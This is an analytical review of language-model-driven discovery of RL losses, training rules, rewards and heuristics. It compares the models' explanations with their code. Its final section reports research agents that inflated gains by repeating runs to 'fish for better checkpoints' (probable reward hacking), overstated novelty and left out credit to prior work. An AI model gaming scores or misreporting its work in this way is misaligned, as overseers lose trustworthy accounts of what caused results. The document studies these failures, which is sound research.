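PPO collects a batch of actions with the current policy and then updates the policy several times on that batch. For each action, let r be its new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. Maximizing rA alone would reward ever larger changes, so PPO in effect maximizes

rA − D(r, A),

where D is the drift function:

D = max(0, [r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] · A).

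The clip function returns the value nearest to r within the given range, and ε was 0.2 in these experiments. If A = 2 and r = 1.5, then D = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the objective is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, the same as at r = 1.2. Raising r above 1.2 for a good action (one with a positive advantage), or lowering it below 0.8 for a bad one, therefore doesn't increase the objective. Researchers disagree about how much of PPO's success this clipping explains.

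A theory called mirror learning gives guarantees for algorithms of this kind if the drift function meets three conditions:

- It is never negative, so a change of policy never earns a bonus.
- It is zero at r = 1, where the policy has not changed.
- Its slope is zero at r = 1, so the advantage alone decides the direction of the first small step.

The three conditions can rule out a bad drift function, but they can't show that one is good, because a function that is zero everywhere meets all of them without limiting anything.

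### o3-mini's notes on its drift functions

The prompt listed the three conditions and suggested using r − 1 or log r to meet them. o3-mini's first proposal failed because of a programming error. The repaired version, "log_clip_penalty_v2", became the best function for Ant:

- D = |A|(log r − ε)² if A > 0 and log r > ε
- D = |A|(−ε − log r)² if A < 0 and log r < −ε
- D = 0 otherwise

This function meets all three conditions because of its threshold. In its note on the first version, which has the same formula, o3-mini instead gave the reason as "a squared term multiplied by the absolute advantage". The squaring isn't needed, because D is zero for every r between 0.82 and 1.22, which makes it flat at r = 1, and the differences inside the brackets are already positive wherever they apply. In its note on the next function, o3-mini correctly attributed the zero slope to the threshold.

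The squaring affects how strongly D restrains the policy. For a good action beyond the threshold, the slope of D is 2A(log r − ε)/r, which never exceeds 0.60A when ε is 0.2. The slope of rA is A, so the penalty cancels at most 60% of the push toward a larger r, and the objective keeps rewarding increases in r without limit. The table lists the ratio, if any, at which each drift function in the printed conversation stops the push, as calculated for this reference.

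| Drift function | Good action: push stops at r = | Bad action: push stops at r = | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.970 |
| log_clip_penalty_v2 | Never | 0.60 | 0.975 |
| squared_log_clip | Never | 0.60 | 0.941 |
| exp_taper_drift | 1.07, but resumes above 1.28 | 0.93, but resumes below 0.72 | 0.630 |

All four functions meet the three conditions, but their scores range from 0.630 to 0.975. The best one doesn't limit increases for good actions, although the prompt described limiting large changes as the purpose of a drift function. Perhaps this mattered little because PPO made only four passes over each batch, which may have kept r close to 1.

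The second and third functions differ only when an update has changed an action's probability in the wrong direction, for example by making a good action less likely. In that case, "squared_log_clip" adds a further push in the right direction. It still scored lower, but the conversation has only one score for each function, so the difference could be chance.

o3-mini's note on "exp_taper_drift" describes a penalty that rises smoothly with the size of the change. It omits that the penalty levels off at |A|, so a policy that has already moved far faces almost no additional penalty for moving further. This leveling off could explain the low score, but so could the unusually tight hold near r = 1. The last function in the printed conversation also levels off.

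For MinAtar, the best function was "log_poly_clip". With x = log r / ε, it is

D = max(0, [x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2)] · A).

A comment in the code correctly explains that the bracket behaves like x⁴/8 near x = 0, so its value and slope both vanish there. But the bracket is never negative, so whenever A is negative, the product is at most zero and D is zero. The function therefore puts no limit on how far training can reduce the probability of a bad action. o3-mini kept the maximum with zero from PPO's formula but replaced the bracket. PPO's bracket becomes negative when r falls below 0.8, so multiplying it by a negative A gives a positive penalty. For good actions, the push toward higher probability stops at r = 1.19, almost the same as in PPO.

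Goldie and colleagues attribute the good results on new tasks to the similarity between o3-mini's functions and PPO. The algebra only partly supports this. The Ant function sets no limit for good actions and the MinAtar function sets none for bad ones, so each resembles PPO's clipping on only one side. No experiment tested whether the similarity caused the good results.

Unlike GPT-4 in the DiscoPOP search, o3-mini did not comment on any score in the printed part of the conversation, so it didn't misread any there. In its notes, it described each function and argued that the function was valid, but it gave almost no reasons for moving from one idea to the next. That leaves little to check about whether it reported its reasons accurately.

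### Readability and faithfulness

Goldie and colleagues rate the interpretability of o3-mini's algorithms as good, that of symbolic distillation as medium and that of neural networks as bad. They explain that the language model describes its proposals in plain text, while symbolic distillation produces formulas full of constants. They state that the ratings are subjective. They did not ask readers to predict what an algorithm would do or to find a mistake in one, and did not compare the model's descriptions with the code.

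The rating combines the clarity of the code with the quality of its notes and comments. o3-mini's code is short and has sensible variable names, so a reader can find out in a few minutes that "log_poly_clip" ignores bad actions. The notes and comments do not help the reader see this. If anything, a correct remark about x⁴/8 makes the function look more carefully checked than it was.

Formulas without explanations can be checked the same way, though it takes longer. The symbolic formula for Ant contains terms such as the hyperbolic tangent of a squared hyperbolic tangent, but it meets all three conditions. The MinAtar formula, as printed, breaks two of them. With A = 1, its slope at r = 1 is about 0.57, and its value is negative when r is slightly below 1. Both formulas performed about as well as the networks they imitate, so meeting the conditions doesn't seem to have been necessary for a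 good result either.

A more serious mismatch appears in an optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter updates. Goldie and colleagues gave o3-mini several extra inputs, including a number that rises from 0 in a network's first layer to 1 in its last. In the best optimizer for Ant, o3-mini multiplied each update by 1 minus this number. Its comments divide the code into ten numbered steps, which makes it very readable, and they label this multiplier a damping factor. But the factor is zero in the last layer, so that layer never learns. The optimizer failed badly, and Goldie and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model could not use so many inputs correctly. The frozen layer is a more specific explanation that is consistent with theirs, but nobody has tested it by retraining the network with the factor corrected.

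### Training rules evolved under a ban

o3-mini could change only one part of an algorithm at a time. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write entire training rules, with the policy network and optimizer fixed. Each model carried out two searches of ten generations, in which it rewrote one mechanism of an existing rule or combined two rules. The researchers trained every candidate on five tasks with five seeds each. GPT-5.2's searches reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 and Claude's 0.37 to 0.47, so only GPT-5.2's two winners went on to further analysis.

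To encourage new ideas, the researchers prohibited three standard mechanisms:

- actor-critic structures, in which a second network (the critic) judges the policy's actions
- temporal-difference errors, which compare successive predictions of future reward
- bootstrapped values, which use the model's own predictions as training targets

The printed initial prompt also rules out cross-entropy methods and imitation learning, and the printed prompts for later generations rule out anything that imitates returns (sums of rewards over time) or advantages. The initial prompt also tells the model to avoid the names and terminology of existing algorithms. A model that follows this instruction cannot explain that its rule resembles a known method, even if it recognizes the resemblance.

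The paper describes the two winning rules in words and formulas but does not print their code or GPT-5.2's original proposals, so some of the explanations may be the researchers' own. CG-FPD uses a learned model of the task to plan ahead:

1. It samples short sequences of actions close to what the policy would do.
2. It predicts where each sequence leads and scores it by predicted reward and by the chance that the episode continues.
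3. It samples again near the best sequences. This is the cross-entropy method.
4. It averages the first actions of the resulting sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
5. It trains the policy to copy that average.

DF-CWP-CP also predicts a few steps ahead, but it adjusts the policy directly by following the slope of a "desirability" score through the learned model. The score for each step is

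o = c(r̂ − λ_d d̂) − λ_r(1 − c),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ the predicted chance that the episode ends, and c the model's confidence in its predictions, between 0 and 1. The constants λ_d and λ_r set the penalties for ending the episode and for low confidence. The rule squashes each score with the hyperbolic tangent and adds up the results, with less weight on later steps.

The main text expands CG-FPD as "Confidence-Guided Forward Policy Distillation", but the appendix expands it as "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation". The terms "cross-entropy" and "distillation" are accurate, but the rule as described has no confidence estimate and nothing fractal about it.

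Neither rule contains a critic, a temporal-difference error or a bootstrapped value, so both respect the ban described in the main text. Other forbidden mechanisms did return:

| Forbidden in a printed prompt | What the winning rules do |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy methods | CG-FPD refines its plans with the cross-entropy method |
| Imitation learning | CG-FPD trains the policy to copy the planner |
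| Returns | Both rules add up predicted rewards over several steps |
| Advantages | CG-FPD weights each plan by its score relative to the other plans |

The entry on returns contradicts Sygkounas and colleagues, who write that the desirability total is not a return. Suppose confidence is complete, the model predicts no ending, and each predicted reward is 0.1. The hyperbolic tangent of 0.1 is 0.0997, so the total is almost exactly the discounted return divided by the number of steps. The hyperbolic tangent matters when rewards are large, but the total is still a kind of return. As for advantages, only the comparison between plans counts in CG-FPD, as in GRPO. Two plans with scores of 3 and 2 get the same weights as two plans with scores of 103 and 102.

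The prompts for later generations don't repeat the ban on cross-entropy methods and imitation, which may be how both entered the rules. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules recombine existing mechanisms and are not fundamentally new.

### Why the evolved rules solve MountainCar

Sygkounas and colleagues credit the results to planning and state a purpose for each component. In DF-CWP-CP, confidence weighting is meant to discourage the policy from exploiting errors in the learned model. A "controllability" term, which rewards actions that strongly affect desirability, is meant to provide a signal when rewards are sparse or flat.

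MountainCar is a good task for checking these explanations. A weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and it receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the top or runs out of time. CG-FPD averaged −105.8 and DF-CWP-CP −108.7, better than PPO (−128.1) and the other standard algorithms compared, but the printed planning formulas do not favour reaching the top.

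CG-FPD subtracts the median reward before planning. All rewards in MountainCar are −1, so every reward becomes 0. The rest of the score includes a bonus for each step the episode continues, which rewards not reaching the top. DF-CWP-CP applies a penalty when it predicts that the episode will end, although in MountainCar an ending within the planned steps normally means success.

The controllability term doesn't fill the gap. It measures how much desirability changes when the action changes. If the predicted reward is the same for every action and no ending is in sight, only the confidence c can make a difference. Setting r̂ = −1 and d̂ = 0 in the formula gives

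o = −λ_r − (1 − λ_r)c.

If λ_r is below 1, this score rises as confidence falls. The planner would then favor low-confidence transitions, which is the opposite of the stated purpose of confidence weighting. This preference might also be why the rule works here, because favoring unfamiliar situations would eventually get the car up the hill. The paper doesn't report λ_r, so this is only a possibility.

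Selection may also have contributed. The researchers tuned the internal constants of the evolved rules separately for each task and describe no such tuning for the standard algorithms. For every algorithm, they report the best checkpoint of each training run. A run on MountainCar has about a hundred checkpoints, so one may be good even if training was not steadily improving the policy. The researchers note that the learning curves rise and fall.

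CG-FPD did far better than the standard algorithms on Swimmer, scoring 248 against 95 for PPO. The evolved rules were less successful on other tasks, so there is less success to explain. On the walking robot Walker2d, CG-FPD scored 1,604, while PPO scored 3,163 and SAC, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, scored 4,595.

### What the ablations tested

Neither of the two ablations removes a component that Sygkounas and colleagues credit. One gives CG-FPD a forbidden mechanism, a bootstrapped estimate of the value beyond the end of each plan. Peak scores fell on all three tasks, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, and varied less between seeds. Sygkounas and colleagues conclude that the lack of long-term value estimates doesn't limit CG-FPD. The result supports only the narrower claim that this particular estimate didn't help a rule whose other settings had been chosen without it.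 The ablation doesn't test whether the cross-entropy step or the restriction to first actions matters.

The other ablation varies α, a weight the search uses when it combines two rules. The system chooses the second parent by a score of α times fitness plus (1 − α) times how much its code differs from that of the first. The best fitness was about 0.50 with α = 0, 0.56 with α = 1, and 0.65 to 0.69 with the usual α = 0.5. The paper describes α = 0 as having no structural regularization and α = 1 as having full regularization, and concludes that enforcing similarity helps. But in the printed formula, α = 1 ignores structure and α = 0 rewards difference, not similarity. This mistake undermines the paper's explanation of the two extremes, but not the finding that the middle value works better.

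### Comments on code that never runs

Li and colleagues compared a language model's comments with the code that ran in their RLDISCOVER system. Most studies of this kind don't make that comparison. The system evolves five components of the algorithms SAC, PPO and DQN. DQN estimates the value of each possible action and chooses the one with the highest value.

The paper's ablations test the search, not the losses it found. The paper describes robust losses, which limit the influence of large errors, as better than squared error on 16 of 17 SAC tasks, but 16 is only the number of winning programs that contain such a loss. Since robust losses have been common in reinforcement learning for a decade, a language model may propose them often whether or not they cause the gains.

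One of these losses, printed in simplified form, shows why the cause is hard to guess. For errors below a threshold δ, the loss is the squared error divided by 2δ, and above δ it grows linearly. The program sets δ to a running average of the 90th percentile of recent errors. For about nine errors in ten, the loss is therefore a rescaled squared error with an extra weight on overestimates. The slower growth above δ could still be important, because the largest errors dominate an ordinary squared loss. But the rescaling or the extra weight could also be responsible, and nobody has tested them separately.

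The comments on the DQN programs contain a plainer kind of error. SAC keeps two value estimates, and many of its evolved programs blend them in new ways. DQN, as implemented here, has only one, but the model still included code for blending two in all four winning DQN programs. That code never runs, yet the comments in three of the programs present it as the main change. For LunarLander, the model also described a gradual adjustment of how much future rewards count, but placed it in the same unused branch.

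Part of the reason is that the model wrote its functions from a template shared by several algorithms, so a comment can describe a function correctly but be wrong about what happens when DQN calls it. A reader who checked the comment only against the function's code would find no error.

Li and colleagues also found that the winning PPO program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, has an entropy term with the opposite sign from the one in their own training code. It discourages the varied actions that the usual term encourages. The program still raised the average return from 1,920 to 3,526, with little variation between seeds, so the search kept it.

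Li and colleagues listed the changes in each program based on the code that runs, ignoring the model's descriptions. By that standard, none of the four DQN programs changed how the algorithm calculates its value targets, although all four contain unused code that would change it.

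## Eureka's reward reflection and whether written reasoning helps a search

In DiscoPOP, GPT-4 had to explain a single score. An earlier system, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), gives GPT-4 a record of how each part of its proposal behaved during training. The proposals are reward functions, which score a simulated robot's behaviour at every step, and PPO trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. PPO's loss stays fixed, but the same question about explanations arises because GPT-4 gives reasons for each change to the reward.

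In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions and PPO trains a policy with each. The best reward function is the one whose policy gets the highest task score, a separate measure that GPT-4 cannot change. GPT-4 then receives that reward function with a report on the policy's training and writes 16 revisions. The search runs for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues repeated it five times per task. The final rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

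### Measurements and their interpretation

A simple program produces the report that Ma and colleagues call a "reward reflection". GPT-4's code has to return each component of the reward separately. The program records the average value of each component, the task score and the episode length at regular intervals, then lists these numbers in the next prompt.

These numbers are measurements, but GPT-4's interpretation of them can be wrong even when every number is right. The researchers also steer that interpretation through the prompt. They tell GPT-4 that if a component's values barely change, training cannot optimize that component as written, and they suggest rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. When GPT-4 gives this diagnosis, it may just be applying their rule.

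### A worked example

In the ShadowHand task, a simulated hand must turn an object to a target orientation, after which it gets a new target. The task score counts consecutive successes. The reward from the first round had one component,

exp(−20 · |d − 1| / 2),

where d measures how well the object's orientation agrees with the target and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 received these numbers, among others:

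| Quantity | First snapshot | Second snapshot | Last snapshot | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation reward | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Consecutive successes | 0.00 | 0.83 | 8.83 | 9.29 |
| Episode length | 7 | 384 | 434 | 482 |

GPT-4 judged the rotation reward stable and "mostly adequate", but said the varying episode lengths might indicate inconsistent performance. It recommended a penalty for large angular velocities "to reinforce stable spinning behavior". The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 with the revised reward.

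The code does not penalize large angular velocities. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 5 and exp(−10(speed − 5)) above it, so it is largest just past the threshold and then quickly falls toward zero. It is 0.90 at a speed of 5.01, 0.37 at 5.1 and less than 0.01 at 5.5 (calculated for this reference, like the other derived figures below). An object that spins at 10 receives almost no penalty, and it would have to pass through the penalized band to slow to below 5. GPT-4's summary of the new reward repeats the claim that it penalizes large velocities, which is inaccurate. A reward that Ma and colleagues print in the main text has the same kind of penalty, with the threshold at 0.5.

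The cause of the higher score is unknown. Both scores come from single training runs, and the search picked each reward as the best of its batch, so much of the 12% gain could be chance. The narrow penalty could also have helped in some way that GPT-4 did not describe.

### What component curves can reveal

The rotation reward stayed almost flat after the second snapshot, while the number of successes grew about tenfold. GPT-4 took the flat curve as a sign that the component was adequate. Under the rule in the prompt, a flat curve would mean that training could not optimize the component. The curve may also have stayed flat because a hand that succeeds more often gets new targets more often, and each new target lowers the average reward again.

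The formula may also contain an error. The simulator represents an orientation with four numbers, a quaternion, and reversing the sign of all four leaves the orientation unchanged. But for a perfectly placed object, the reversal changes d from 1 to −1 and drops the reward from 1 to almost 0. The curve cannot show whether this happened often, but recording the rotation reward at each success would.

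A similar problem affects a ShadowHand reward that Ma and colleagues present as evidence that Eureka can discover new design principles. The reward scored 1.45 on a scale where the human-written reward scores 1, even though the two correlate negatively. According to a comment in the code, one line keeps the orientation distance between 0 and 1, but the line allows values from −1 to 0.5, and an object turned 180 degrees away from the target earns the same rotation reward as one on target. This mistake may explain the negative correlation better than a new principle does.

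A reward component can also stay flat because the robot already satisfies it. In another example, a humanoid had to run as fast as possible, with one reward for speed and one for the height of its torso. The speed reward rose from 1 to 204, while the height reward stayed near 3.27, which corresponds to a torso about 1.2 metres above the ground. GPT-4 wrote that the height reward had "little impact on the learning process" because its values were nearly identical.

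That doesn't follow, because the robot collects the height reward at every step, so even a constant reward favours longer episodes, and the episodes grew from 32 steps to 136. The height reward may have mattered early in training, when it was three times as large as the speed reward, and very little later. GPT-4 rescaled both rewards to balance them, and the new code does this. At a speed of 5, the speed reward fell from about 45 times the height reward to 2.4 times. GPT-4 also added a penalty for energy use in the same revision, so although the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, it is impossible to tell which of the changes helped.

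A component that improves does not necessarily cause success either. The speed reward is calculated from speed, so it would rise with anything that made the humanoid faster. Ma and colleagues started from a human-written reward in a task where two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket. In that run, both hands quickly moved closer to the handles they had to grasp, but the success rate never exceeded 0.01.

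A third component, which rewards bringing the spout to the bucket, stayed close to zero. It switches on only when the summed finger distances of each hand are below 0.7, and the left hand's average was above 0.7 at nine of the ten snapshots. Reading the curves together with the code therefore shows where training probably got stuck, which the success rate alone would not show. After one round of revision, the best new reward reached a success rate of 0.91, compared with 0.11 for the original.

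### Removing the measurements or the reasoning

To test the value of reward reflection, Ma and colleagues reduced it to the task score at each snapshot. The average human-normalized score on the nine Isaac simulator tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. This suggests that measurements of the reward components help. The comparison doesn't test whether GPT-4's written reasoning helps, because GPT-4 could still write an analysis of the remaining scores.

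*MLREF* (2026), which describes a later system for designing rewards, reports a complementary test in which the researchers kept the raw training feedback but removed the model's written reflection on it. Performance fell by 53.3% on average over three tasks, so the reflection seems to have added something beyond the raw feedback. However, the test also removed the reflection that the model writes before any training, so part of the drop may come from poorer initial planning rather than missing diagnoses.

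A test in the DiscoPOP paper suggests the opposite. In a small preliminary search, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose losses for CIFAR-10, a benchmark for classifying small images, and trained a network with each loss for five passes through the data. They ran the search with and without the "thoughts" in GPT-4's context, averaged the results over three runs, and concluded that the search was robust to this choice. Hiding the scores did make the search worse and left GPT-4 unable to refine its ideas. If GPT-4 still wrote a new thought before each loss, the comparison only shows that rereading old thoughts made little difference.

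Three runs are also too few to establish that thoughts have no effect. If each version's results have standard deviation s across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 2.3s in each direction. If s is half a percentage point of best accuracy, the thoughts could be raising or lowering accuracy by up to about 1.1 points even if the two averages were identical. With three runs per version, an effect would have to be about 3s for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 1s with the same probability would take about 17 runs per version.

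### Evolving ideas together with code

Research on heuristics, the rules of thumb that programs use for problems too hard to solve exactly, has found larger effects. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that stores each heuristic's code with a short description, called a "thought". The search gives GPT-3.5 several parent heuristics, and the model describes a new idea and then implements it.

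The researchers tested this on bin packing, where a program must pack items as they arrive, using as few bins as possible. The table shows the extra bins used as a percentage of a theoretical minimum, so lower is better.

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, no evolution | 2.76 | 1.92 | 2.65 | 2.44 |
| Code only | 2.92 | 1.25 | 3.53 | 2.57 |
| Thoughts only in the prompts | 3.72 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
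| Both in the prompts, new code written separately | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Full version | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Every run of the full version beat every other run. If the full version were no better than the code-only version, its runs would still take the top three of six places by chance one time in 20. If all four evolutionary versions were equally good, its runs would take the top three places overall one time in 220. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the full version's lead over the other versions as a group, but the evidence that it is better than the code-only version is modest.

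The code-only version removes both the descriptions of the parents that GPT-3.5 reads and the description of an idea that it writes before the code. The thoughts also did poorly when GPT-3.5 could not see the parents' code. They may work as labels that help the model find the important part of a program. If so, they need to be roughly accurate about the code but not about why it scores well.

Another comparison by Liu and colleagues gives mixed results. Both versions used a single type of prompt, a request for a heuristic as different as possible from its parents. The researchers tested the best heuristic from each search on six sets of problems, which differ in the number of items and the capacity of the bins.

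| Test set | Code only (%) | With thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 148.6 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 items, capacity 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 items, capacity 100 | 24.6 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 items, capacity 500 | 150.9 | 58.2 |
| 5,000 items, capacity 500 | 12.5 | 55.5 |
| 10,000 items, capacity 500 | 32.0 | 54.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that thoughts are very beneficial. The version with thoughts did better on the problems most like those used in the search, which had 5,000 items and a capacity of 100, but much worse on two of the six sets. The failures at capacity 500 disappeared only when the search also used other types of prompt.

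### Reflections on pairs of heuristics

*ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went further and had a language model write explicit reflections. The model sees two heuristics, is told which performed better, and writes hints for improving them. These short-term reflections guide the next proposal. The model also condenses them into long-term reflections, which guide changes to the best heuristic so far.

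The researchers removed each kind of reflection in a search for heuristics that find short routes through 100 cities. In one setting the prompts described the problem, and in the other they hid it behind neutral variable names to keep the model from recalling a known solution. The numbers are route lengths, with the reported spread.

| Version | Problem described | Problem hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, no evolution | 8.64 ± 0.13 | 9.74 ± 0.54 |
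| Without long-term reflections | 8.61 ± 0.21 | 9.32 ± 0.71 |
| Without short-term reflections | 8.46 ± 0.01 | 9.05 ± 0.83 |
| Full version | 8.40 ± 0.02 | 8.96 ± 0.82 |

According to Ye and colleagues, all components contribute whether or not the prompts describe the problem. When the prompts described it, short-term reflections had a small effect of 0.7%, which was clearly larger than the spread. When they didn't, the differences of 0.09 and 0.36 were well within the spread, so they don't show that reflection helped.

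This is unfortunate, because the hidden setting is where true explanations should matter most. Ye and colleagues give an example in which the model correctly inferred from the code that the task was to find short routes, and then proposed a better heuristic. The inference could well have helped, but one example can't show how often that happens.

The effect was much larger in another experiment. The researchers let the model change a heuristic 40 times in a row without keeping the best, and repeated this three times. The average route through 50 cities was 6.53 long with short-term reflections and 12.08 without them. Successive scores were also more alike, with a correlation of roughly 0.46 instead of 0.03 (converted from the reported correlation lengths). Ye and colleagues compare the reflections to gradients that point the search in a good direction, but hints that merely discouraged drastic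 changes would also make successive scores more alike and prevent very bad heuristics, even if they gave the wrong reason for a difference in performance.

The benefit also depends on how many candidates a search evaluates. Ye and colleagues allowed 100 evaluations, and warn that the effect of reflection may become hard to see with many more. They cite *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024), a benchmark of four search methods with nine language models and five runs each. They add that many open models of the time were too weak to benefit reliably.

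*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a system that chooses machine-learning algorithms and their settings. Over ten datasets, the system had an average rank of 1.1 with reflection and 1.7 without. If the ranking compared only these two versions, the one with reflection did better on seven datasets, worse on one and equally well on two. The gap became clearer late in the search, after about 110 iterations, which fits the idea that written summaries help a model use a long history.

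### Why a false explanation can help

A search needs proposals that are sometimes better than their parents. As in DiscoPOP, their scores depend only on the code. Suppose one in ten explanations leads GPT-4 to a better reward function. If the outcomes are independent, a batch of 16 contains at least one improvement 81% of the time. Selection then keeps the improvement and its explanation, even if the change worked for a different reason. In the ShadowHand example, a penalty that did not do what GPT-4 described went through this process without a problem.

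Text can also help by making the next step more specific. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova, 2026) separated the diagnosis from the choice of what to do next in a task of forecasting armed conflicts. Structured diagnostic questions did no better than unstructured reflection (F1 accuracy scores of 0.296 and 0.297). Giving the model a vocabulary for types of uncertainty did not help significantly either. Forecasts improved when the type of uncertainty determined the model's next action. If this carries over to loss searches, a suggestion such as "try a smaller penalty" could be useful even when the accompanying diagnosis is wrong.

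Written reflection is less dependable without a selection step. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compares first answers with answers revised after reflection. Human annotators improved on all three tasks, but no language model did so consistently. Every model got worse at predicting film ratings, by 5% to 29%. A search with reliable scores would have discarded most of those revisions.

False explanations can still do harm when they stay in the prompts, as in POISE. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a program search that regularly summarizes recent results into general insights and recommendations, which it adds to later prompts. If a wrong insight keeps the search from testing a good idea, the search will have no score for that idea that could show the insight was wrong.

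These ablations remove text instead of replacing it with false text, so none of them shows whether the truth of an explanation matters. A better experiment would give every version of the search the same measurements and vary only the explanation. One version would receive the model's own diagnosis, another an equally specific diagnosis from an unrelated candidate, and a third a diagnosis that controlled retraining had confirmed. If the unrelated diagnosis worked as well as the model's own, the benefit would come from having a concrete suggestion. If the confirmed diagnosis worked best, an accurate diagnosis would be worth the extra training runs needed to confirm it.

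## Explanations that research agents write after seeing the results

GPT-4 and o3-mini wrote most of their rationales before anyone had trained a model with the proposed loss. A research agent plans experiments, runs them and writes a report, so it already has the results when it explains them, as Gemini did when it wrote its diagnoses for POISE. Its report can still overstate the gain, name the wrong cause, or leave out runs that would change a reader's view of the result. An agent can make one of these mistakes without the others, for example by reporting every score correctly but misunderstanding why its method worked.

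### Two explanations for a diffusion model

An early example comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a Sakana AI system of the same name that proposes ideas, tests them and writes papers about them. One of the system's papers, written with Claude Sonnet 3.5, is about an architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts) rather than a loss function, but it is useful here because the system's developers printed the code and commented on the explanation.

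A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. The models in this experiment generated points in a plane that form a shape, such as a dinosaur. The AI Scientist replaced the usual single network with two branches, a "global" one that receives the coordinates of a point and a "local" one that receives an "upscaled" version of them. A smaller network sets the weight of each branch at each step. According to the generated paper, this lets the model balance overall structure against local detail. On the dinosaur data, the distance between the generated and the true distribution, measured as an estimated KL divergence, fell from 0.989 to 0.862.

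The developers noticed an error in the upscaling. A linear layer turns the two coordinates into four numbers, but the local branch uses only the first two, so the layer has no more useful outputs than inputs. The only designed difference between the branches is then six adjustable numbers. With the usual starting values in PyTorch, the software the system used, the layer also shrinks the coordinates, typically to about 58% of their original spread (both figures were calculated for this reference). The local branch therefore tends to start with a slightly coarser view than the global one. Training could make the layer magnify the coordinates, but the design doesn't require it to.

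The developers suggest that the network instead works as a mixture of experts, in which several networks specialize and another network sets the weight of each. They observed that the weights of the two branches change over the denoising steps, so the branches probably do different things. They accept that a mixture of experts could learn separate global and local branches, as the generated paper describes, but think this needs more rigorous investigation.

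Judging by the code, that could happen without any upscaling. The weights depend only on the denoising step, not on the point being denoised. The early, noisy steps mostly settle the overall shape, and the late steps settle the detail. A branch that specialized in late steps would therefore look "local" whatever its input, so a plot of the changing weights fits both explanations equally well.

Third, the gain may come from size, because two branches have about twice as many parameters as one network. The table shows how the gain should change under each explanation if researchers retrained modified versions. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

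| Modified version | If different input scales cause the gain | If specialization causes it | If size causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches receive the original coordinates | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Each branch always counts for half | Shrinks | Shrinks | Remains |
| One network with as many parameters as both branches | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |

The first row distinguishes the agent's explanation from the developers', and the other two distinguish the developers' explanation from the effect of size. Each version would need to be run with several seeds.

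Training the original network with several seeds would also test whether the branch names are arbitrary. If they are, the branch called "local" should dominate the late steps in about half of the runs, and it would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing so in all of eight runs.

The developers compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it succeeded. The generated paper's numbers were more reliable than its explanations. The developers found that its main results exactly matched the experimental logs, and the paper reported every run. However, it described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 on another dataset as a "3.3% improvement" when the score had worsened. A reader could spot that mistake from the two numbers, but would need the code to find the problem with the upscaling.

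### Inflated gains and mechanisms that did little

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested much newer models on a task closer to loss design. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a post-training technique (a way to train a language model further after it has learned from general text) that beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method designed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

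On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups overstated the size of the gain, the novelty of the method and the importance of its mechanism. The gain looked larger than it was because both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which selects for lucky scores just as a search among many candidates does. A careful researcher would also repeat runs, to measure the noise, but would report the average or at least give the baseline the same number of attempts.

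The write-ups gave readers little chance to correct for this, because Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol did not mention them. The transcripts show that both models had recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in ways that defeat the score's purpose, but they leave open how far it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

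Both models also described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that it had copied, but its write-up barely acknowledged them, so readers would probably credit the new mechanism instead. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement, so any explanation of how it improved performance would have been wrong.

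Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. Every sentence about how a mechanism works can match the code while the report as a whole misleads readers about what caused the score. Researchers would find this problem by running an ablation, but not by checking for false sentences.

Two later models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, and their work had the same faults. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not credit SDPO or any other existing work as the basis of its method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented as its main novelty a different change that contributed little to its score.

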